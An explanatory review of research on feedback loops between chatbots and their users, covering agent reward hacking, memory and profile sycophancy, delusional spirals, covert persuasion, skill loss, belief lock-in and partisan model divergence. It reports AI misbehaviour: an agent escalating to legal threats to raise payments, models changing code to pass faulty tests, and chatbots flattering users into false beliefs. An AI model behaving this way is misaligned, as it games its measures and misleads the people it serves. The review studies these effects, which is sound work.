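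This test covers tone and expressed preferences, so it can't show whether the newer models' opinions on moral or political questions are steadier than GPT-5's. The size of the drift also depends on which AI judge scores it, and in one comparison five judges disagreed even about its direction. The drift looks more like a reaction to a type of text than a loop in which each turn pushes the model further, because it was already present at the earliest checkpoint and didn't grow afterwards, and shuffled or unrelated sessions caused about as much of it.

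### Reward hacking without training

An AI agent can form a feedback loop with the world as well as with a person in the chat. Suppose a business owner lets an agent send payment reminders, read the results and rewrite the next batch so that more clients pay within a week. For every 100 clients, polite reminders bring in 30 payments and lose no clients. After several rewrites, the agent is threatening legal action, which brings in 50 payments but drives away five clients. If a prompt payment is worth £20 to the owner and a lost client costs £500, the polite reminders gain £600 and the threats lose £1,500. But the agent's context includes only the payments, so the threats look like an improvement.

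Pan and colleagues described this behaviour in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. The agent refines its outputs without any training step, using the responses they receive, and this causes side effects that its goal doesn't account for. A developer who tests only the agent's first draft will miss the problem, because the first draft is polite. The most direct remedy is to report lost clients to the agent alongside payments.

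*COBALT* (2026) studies a version of this in programming. Models wrote code, saw its test results, and revised it, but the researchers had put errors in some of the tests. The models couldn't edit the tests, so the only way to pass was to change the code. Even the latest models did so in a considerable number of cases, including some where correct code would have failed a faulty test. Some of this may be misplaced trust rather than cheating, since a programmer who believed the tests might have made the same changes.

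### Memory carries the loop into later conversations

Starting a new chat ends the loop, unless a memory feature carries something over from the old one.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that decide what to write down. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and promotes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records the user's preference for this method. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent advises the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

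The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models, each in two agent programs. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent when it hadn't (both figures average four measures of reliance). In 38.8 per cent of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. An agent can therefore present a user's passing opinion as established fact weeks later, and the user may take this for independent confirmation.

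Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have gone along with anyway, so the gap between 68.1 and 35.6 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of the note. An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence. A strong instruction against saving reduced reliance to the level of runs with no note. Editing the stored note also reduced reliance modestly (from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent in one of the programs), and worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Overall, reliance was much lower in newer models, averaging 13 to 15 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, depending on the program, against 53 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

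Many chatbots keep a short profile of the user, which can make them more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a profile distilled from it. The models advised on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts in which an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without any context, 30 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did not suggest any fault on the user's part. The profile raised that share by about 45 percentage points, and the full history raised it by 12. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

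*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from Meta, found a smaller average effect. It counted only cases where the model agreed with the user but should have corrected or qualified what they said. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of such agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the fit between profile and question. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were synthetic, and real profiles are often less complete, so these figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get bad advice.

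### Reported cases of delusional spirals

Some people have come to believe false things during long conversations with chatbots, such as that they have made a revolutionary discovery in physics or that their chatbot has become conscious. Researchers call this a delusional spiral. The press often calls it "AI psychosis", although many of these people have not been diagnosed with psychosis.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, an organisation for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, had documented almost 300 cases by late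 2025, and press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

There are fewer clinical reports. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study of one person by Pierre and colleagues, and a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, which identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Reports like these establish that spirals happen, but not how many of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

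### A formal model of the spiral

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could produce a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly from what they are told. In the model, a user starts out 50 per cent confident that a claim is true. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing a side with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

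Each report multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a simulated user needs twelve more reports for a falsehood than against it to become 99 per cent sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never become that sure of a falsehood in 100 rounds, but half of them do with a chatbot that always backs the opinion they have just voiced, inventing facts when necessary. The more confident a user is, the more often she voices the belief, and the chatbot confirms it each time. This is mathematically the same process as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where clicks raised a viewer's interest and interest raised the chance of a click.

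Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts removes one of its options, but it can still choose which facts to report. If the user voices the false belief, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the time. Only 40 per cent of all facts do. If she voices the true belief, a fact for the false one reaches her just 16 per cent of the time, when both facts support it. For a user with confidence q in the falsehood, the share of reports that favour it is therefore

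0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

This exceeds one half when q is above 0.71, and the conversation then tends to drive her further from the truth even if the chatbot states only true facts. When q is lower, the conversation tends to pull her back towards the truth. If only 60 per cent of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic and the rest are impartial, the threshold rises to 0.85. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models in 2025.

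Another simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. She therefore gave its reports less weight, which made spirals much rarer but did not eliminate them. Moderate flattery was more dangerous to her than constant flattery, because she could tell when a chatbot flattered her in most of its replies. She was also more vulnerable to a chatbot that reported true information selectively than to one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

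The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require a careless or irrational user. They are weak evidence of how often spirals occur, because the simulated user learns about the claim only from the chatbot. A friend or a newspaper that supplied even one impartial fact per round would move her beliefs towards the truth. Torres's situation was closer to hers than most people's is, because he had cut ties with his family.

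### Rates within the logs

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message, and in a sample its labels matched those of the majority of human readers 78 per cent of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. Sycophancy of some kind appeared in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages by one of the paper's counts and more than 80 per cent by another.

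The logs also show each side responding to the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached may also have invited such declarations and stayed longer.

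All these rates describe people who came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the chats (81 per cent) were with GPT-4o, so the figures may not apply to current models. Without similar logs from unharmed users, we can't tell which of the chatbots' behaviours were unusual. The 300 documented cases don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many went unreported. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, but Moore and colleagues advise caution about any proportion based on automated labelling. A count of people in distress also doesn't show whose distress a chatbot made worse. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful cases and of borderline ones, in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm.

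## What repeated use changes in users

Unlike the logs of delusional spirals, experiments that randomly assign people to different systems can show how chatbots change users in general. Most of these experiments cover only half of the feedback loop, the model's effect on the user, because the model doesn't learn from the participants.

### Judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested something closer to a full feedback loop. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the average face was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as "more sad".

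Another 50 people then judged 300 groups. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they called 49.9 per cent of groups sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61 per cent sad in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, of which 53 per cent were "sad", it called every group sad. Like Taori and Hashimoto's photo tagger, a network that can't tell the groups apart does best by always giving the more common answer.

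A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. People who had studied the first participants' answers called 55 per cent of groups sad. Those who then saw this second set of answers moved only from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Besides changing the information people received, the network influenced them more when it was labelled as an AI. When it disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 33 per cent of the time if they knew it was an AI, and 17 per cent if the researchers had told them it was a person. Answers that came from people also had more influence when they were labelled as an AI's (32 against 11 per cent).

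The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a second task, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that went right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

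Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. People who had seen these pictures became more likely to choose a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

In the faces experiment, the bias passed from people to a network and on to other people. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so we don't know whether another round would have increased the bias further. People working alone tended to lose their bias with practice, which would have worked against a further increase.

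### Confidence and willingness to apologise

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, which usually have no correct answer, unlike questions about faces or dots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

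Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after agreement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

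| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault if the AI had agreed with them, compared with 75 per cent if it had criticised them.

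These differences don't show how much of the effect came from agreement making people more certain and how much from criticism making them humbler. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The researchers also measured intentions after a single exchange, so the results don't show whether anyone later failed to apologise.

Labelling a reply as AI or human did not change people's judgements of the dispute, although they trusted replies labelled as AI less. But in the faces task, the AI label made people far more likely to switch. Perhaps people expect a machine to be good at assessing faces quickly, but judge a reply about a dispute mainly by its arguments.

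The agreeable replies changed the information people received, partly by mentioning the other person's point of view less often. It is unclear whether they also made people revise their views less in response to new information. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the other person's account afterwards and measuring how much each group's views changed.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would complete the feedback loop, but the experiments did not include that step.

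In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. Sycophantic AI gradually made contact with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If people respond by using the chatbot more, the effect could reinforce itself.

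### Political opinions

A chatbot can agree with a user whenever they ask for advice, but it can argue for a policy unnoticed only when the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on covert persuasion about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from three US states, first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of the policy whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

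| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean movement towards the chatbot's side. The covert effect is very small and may be zero.

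After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, and the policy came up in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

The effect was small only partly because few users saw the argument. After Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never saw it, the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the top third for openings in their earlier chats had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their views moved no further. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

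The comparison is somewhat biased towards the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded by the same proportion, about 0.22 standard deviations would remain, still more than six times the covert effect.

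Users in the covert-argument group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others. If suspicious users eventually left, that would limit the chatbot's influence.

The hidden instruction altered users' inputs, and the experiment measured only the chatbot's effect on users; the chatbot did not learn from their reactions. Training it on those reactions might make it better at choosing its openings, much as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned which users to mislead.

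### Vocabulary and phrasing

People may also pick up a chatbot's way of speaking. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases typical of predictive text and chatbots, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. But people said "sounds good" long before chatbots existed, so a rise in its use wouldn't show that chatbots caused it. A faster rise among heavy chatbot users than among similar people who seldom use one would be better evidence.

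The similarity that Dolezal and colleagues found among AI-written websites also doesn't show whether repeated use changes how people write. A person who publishes a model's draft may still write as they always did when working alone. To measure such a change, researchers would have to compare people's unaided writing before and after months of AI use.

The evidence about how people phrase their requests is more direct. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free chatbot service. They separated what each opening message asked for from how the user worded it, such as "please", "can you" or a bare command. Among long-term users, the number of tasks grew steadily, while the number of phrasings soon levelled off. According to their fitted curves, an average user has tried about 4 kinds of task after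 five conversations and 14 after twenty, while the number of phrasings rises only from about 2 to 3.5.

The phrasing of each user's requests became more uniform, but the differences between users did not shrink. This counts against the idea that chatbots push everybody towards one way of writing, at least in prompts.

Early choices tended to last. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. This may only reflect how polite they already were. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between users, but using "please" early is itself one of those differences, so the model can't distinguish the effect of habit from that of character. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes.

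### Whether users stop exploring

When users of the same service moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. The other phrasings had been available all along, but users had stopped trying them.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examined whether there is a similar narrowing in what people use a chatbot for. The study followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and sorted their conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects. The number of different purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters of a user's active days. This needn't contradict the steady growth in tasks that Zhu and colleagues found, because someone can bring a new problem every day and still ask for the same kind of help, such as writing an email.

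The narrowing didn't appear in public logs from WildChat, the service Zhu and colleagues studied. Users with low or moderate activity explored more over time, and the most active users showed no significant change. The logs identify users only by a coded internet address, so they may count one person as several, or several people as one.

Most user habits changed little with repeated use. The complexity of messages to Bing Copilot rose by about half overall, but by only 6 to 10 per cent within individual users' histories. Most of the overall increase came from new users who wrote differently from the start. A researcher who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that people had learned to write better prompts.

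Settling into a habit can also be useful. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a supportive chatbot with a memory for two weeks. Their opening accounts of what was troubling them became about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or about a third shorter over the two weeks. They used the chatbot as often as before and rated it slightly more helpful in the second week (5.14) than in the first (4.94). They may have learned how much detail the chatbot needed or grown tired of typing, but it is hard to tell without a comparison group.

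To isolate the effect of personalisation, *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 participants ask for advice daily for five days, from either an ordinary model or one personalised with their earlier conversations or a questionnaire. Personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. The chatbot and its users influenced each other, because the chatbot stored what people told it while they adjusted to its replies.

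### Practice, skill and reliance

Users who regularly hand over work to AI may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which AI help improved immediate results, but people remembered less or performed worse once the help stopped. The paper proposes a mathematical model of how such losses could build up.

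Suppose a user faces many similar tasks. Write s for the user's skill and a for the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and d for the share of tasks that the user delegates. The average error is (1 − s)² when the user does the task and (1 − a)² when the AI does it. Skill and delegation then change at these rates:

change in s = s(1 − s) · [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f·d·s]

change in d = v·d(1 − d) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

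In the first equation, practice raises skill faster when the user does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. Delegation lowers skill, and f sets the strength of this effect. In the second equation, the user delegates more while the AI makes smaller errors than the user does, and less once the user does better than the AI. The parameter v sets how fast delegation changes. The factors s(1 − s) and d(1 − d) keep s and d between 0 and 1.

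If the user always delegated the same share, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With f = 2 and 30 per cent delegation, that level is 0.54. When delegation responds to results, the user ends up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

A user's starting skill and rate of delegation determine whether they become fully skilled or fully dependent on the AI. If the AI has a skill of 0.5, with f = 2 and v = 3, and the user starts with a skill of 0.4, the boundary is at about 24 per cent delegation. A user who begins by delegating 20 per cent of tasks eventually becomes fully skilled, while one who begins at 30 per cent becomes fully dependent. Delegation looks sensible for the second user at first, because it cuts their average error from 0.36 to 0.33. Their error eventually settles at the AI's 0.25, whereas without AI they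 would have practised until it approached zero.

A better AI lowers the starting point above which users become dependent. If the AI's skill is 0.7, the user who starts at 20 per cent also becomes dependent. The work is better, with an error of only 0.09, but the user can't do it alone.

In these equations, the feedback loop occurs within the user, while the AI stays the same. Less practice lowers skill, lower skill raises reliance, and more reliance reduces practice. When people delegate work, they get fewer results of their own to learn from.

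### Moving the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi examine three interventions that make the skilled end state easier to reach:

- Users cut their reliance faster when their own work is better than the AI's.
- Users count an extra cost for each delegated task, to reflect the skill they may lose.
- A teacher penalises AI-written work when they detect it.

Another possible change is to make reliance rise and fall more slowly. It is the only one of the four that weakens updating. The table shows the boundary under each change, calculated from the equations with the values above. A user who starts by delegating a share below the boundary ends up fully skilled.

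| Change | User with skill 0.4 | User with skill 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 53% |
| Reliance falls twice as fast when the user does better | 24% | 63% |
| Extra cost of 0.11 per delegated task | 43% | 73% |
| Penalty that doubles the AI's error, with 44% detection | 43% | 73% |
| Reliance changes at a third of the speed, both ways | 29% | 42% |

Cutting reliance faster helps only people who are already better than the AI, because only they see their own work turn out better. The cost and the penalty help both users, because they make delegation less attractive at every level of skill. With these numbers, each makes the AI's error seem to be 0.36 instead of 0.25, so their effects are identical. They change the inputs to the user's decision by altering the results the user responds to, and the user can still choose to delegate.

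Less skilled users benefit from adjusting their reliance on AI more slowly, because they have more time to practise before that reliance grows. Slower adjustment harms more skilled users who already delegate a lot, because they lose skill before they cut back. An expert who starts by delegating half of their tasks recovers if they adjust at the normal speed, but becomes dependent if they adjust at a third of that speed.

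The two end states are extreme partly because the model assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate, and lose all their skill if they never practise. In a variant where users also learn from the AI's answers, heavy reliance no longer eliminates their skill. If this learning is as strong as the forgetting, their skill settles at half the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi still found two end states in this and their other variants, but they haven't fitted the model to data from real users.

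The paper does describe how to test its model. The model predicts that people who start on opposite sides of the boundary will drift apart in both skill and reliance, while people on the same side will end up alike. Researchers would need to set occasional tasks without AI, because work done with a chatbot doesn't show how well the user could have done it alone.

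## One shared model or several with separate audiences

Huang and Vishnoi's equations describe one user and one AI, but millions of people use the same few chatbots, and what some of them tell a chatbot can influence the answers it gives to others. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that if everybody learns from a single model, and it learns from them, a population could settle on the same false belief. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that people with different politics could choose different models and make those models diverge through their feedback.

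### How a shared model counts evidence twice

Suppose 100 business owners want to know how late clients usually pay. Every week, each owner learns a little more from their own clients, tells a chatbot what they now believe, and reads its summary of what all the owners believe. The summary includes the owner's own report, but the owner treats the whole summary as independent evidence and becomes more confident. The next week, the owner reports this more confident belief, and the chatbot includes it in the summary everyone reads.

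Qiu and colleagues describe each belief by an estimate and a precision, which measures how much evidence seems to support the estimate. N counts the model and its users together, so there are N − 1 users. The model multiplies the precision of each user's report by λ₁, its trust in users, and each user multiplies the precision of the model's answer by λ₂, their trust in the model. If only the users make observations, then

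model's precision = (N − 1)λ₁ × user's precision

user's next precision = own evidence + λ₂ × model's precision.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

user's next precision = own evidence + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × user's earlier precision.

Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the evidence already in circulation by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With N = 101 and trust of 0.09 each way, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Every observation then counts 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … times, or about 5.3 times. Because this applies equally to all observations, the errors still average out and beliefs converge on the truth.

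When trust is 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21, and an observation is counted 34 times after ten trips round the loop and 256 times after twenty. Later observations never carry as much weight as earlier ones, so the users lock in to whatever the early evidence happened to suggest, and new evidence can't correct them.

Qiu and colleagues' theorem mistakenly refers to users' private estimates, which rest only on their own observations and so always approach the truth. The proof and simulations concern the estimates users form after hearing from the model, and the result holds for those.

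### How large the error is

A locked-in belief may still be close to the truth. In the example with trust of 0.11, the final estimate is effectively an average of about 2,100 observations, mostly early ones. If their errors are independent, the estimate's typical error is about 2 per cent of a single observation's. Lock-in does more damage when early observations share an error. For example, if all the owners started during a postal strike, they would keep expecting late payments long after it ended.

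If every extra report makes the model more confident, the product grows with N, and a model with millions of users would probably cross the threshold. If the model averages the reports instead of adding up their precision, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is just λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their analysis leaves out fact-checking and whatever a model learns without human data, both of which would work against lock-in.

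### Do users treat the model as independent?

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot then showed them another sequence. When the sequences came from a list prepared in advance, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. When the chatbot deliberately chose sequences that fit their guess, 8.4 per cent did. With GPT-5.1 without special instructions, 5.9 per cent did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when the chatbot deliberately chose sequences that fit their guess.

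These participants don't seem to have accounted for how the examples depended on their own guesses. In the lock-in hypothesis, a user's belief comes back much later and mixed with other people's, so its return is probably even harder to notice.

People may also keep trusting a model after it makes mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback kept relying on a model that always argued for the false answer. In the final trials, it changed their minds 89 per cent of the time when they started out unsure and 44 per cent when they started out confident.

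However, trust can fall for reasons other than accuracy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had warned people that the model was biased against their side. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in can still occur if trust differs between users and changes slowly, but only if overall trust stays high enough. If trust in a shared model falls sharply among one party's supporters, they may stop learning from it or move to another model.

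### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with 100 simulated people, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held views taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was played by the same model and had access to the group's beliefs. On every topic, views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

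The instructions may explain much of this result. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, and required them to take a clear stance without calling the issue complex. The authority had to pick one of the existing beliefs rather than average them. Repeated copying tends to eliminate rarer views, and people who aren't allowed to hedge are likely to end up at an extreme.

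Language models are also poor at simulating how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their stances more often than the participants but by smaller amounts, took neutral positions too often, and failed to identify which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic views. Qiu and colleagues' simulation did start from real people's views, but a language model still generated every change in those views.

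### Diversity after new releases

Qiu and colleagues drew their evidence from real users from WildChat, the public chat logs that Zhu and colleagues also studied. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from 837,989 conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

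Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues then examined the three dates when WildChat switched to a new model version and had enough data for a comparison. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three. In another measure, of how evenly messages are spread over topics, the trend turned upwards at one date, though this could be chance (p = 0.06).

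Changes in who was using the service could produce such turns, so the researchers also followed individual heavy users. Diversity appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Among light users, those who had more conversations covered a wider range of concepts. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people who find the chatbot unhelpful leave early, while others discover new uses for it.

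The analysis assumes that other influences change smoothly, so that a sudden bend in the trend is evidence of the new version's effect. With only three release dates, something else may have changed at the same time, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Even if the releases caused the drops, this wouldn't establish a feedback loop, because a new version can differ in tone, length, refusals and ability. Any of these could change what people ask about, even if the developer had used no user data. To isolate the loop, a developer could train two versions, one with recent user data and one without, and assign users to them at random.

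A fall in the diversity of concepts also doesn't show that people agree more. If ten people with different interests all start asking about immigration, the measure falls, even if they disagree about immigration as much as ever.

### Users who choose their model

In the lock-in equations, everyone uses the same model, but real users can choose another. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an experiment by Heseltine and colleagues in which 1,884 Americans rated answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one, in which the researchers paid participants for accurate answers. Overall, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

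Other experiments on people had similar results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 per cent of moderates, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them, but reactions to fact-checks by Perplexity, another AI service, did not.

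Companies' reputations have become more partisan too. According to the poll Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* gives some reason to doubt that users will split into separate audiences. It argues that AI can get around people's tendency to avoid sources outside their own social group. But a person who would rather ask an AI than a political opponent may still prefer one AI to another, especially once the AIs have partisan reputations.

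Some developers already target separate audiences. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, and found that new models on conservative social media sites were dividing the market. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall saw some merit in offering models with different political views, because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also worried that people would choose models that only repeat what they already believe.

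### Training on two audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether different audiences would make identical models diverge. They gave one copy of a model feedback from a simulated audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and a second copy feedback from an audience with the reverse split. For each of 500 survey questions, the base model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users each marked the answer most popular with their party as better than the least popular one. The researchers then trained each copy on its audience's choices with DPO.

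The researchers tested two copies of each of three models on 160 new questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. Over five training runs, the two copies gave different answers to an average of 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. When the researchers removed a whole area from training, such as foreign policy or welfare, the Qwen copies still differed on 39.8 per cent of the questions in that area. The differences carried over to removed areas less consistently in the other two models.

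The design exaggerates how divided feedback would be. Besides using a 90/10 split, it makes each party unanimous. If 55 per cent of Democrats prefer one answer and 45 per cent another, every simulated Democrat picks the first. Gentler training produced far less divergence, at 3.1 per cent for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral. Some of the differences may be random, since nobody trained two copies on the same audience, but chance is less likely to explain the consistent political direction.

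In a further test on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers replaced part of each audience with people drawn from the whole survey population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Difference in Democratic share between the audiences | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

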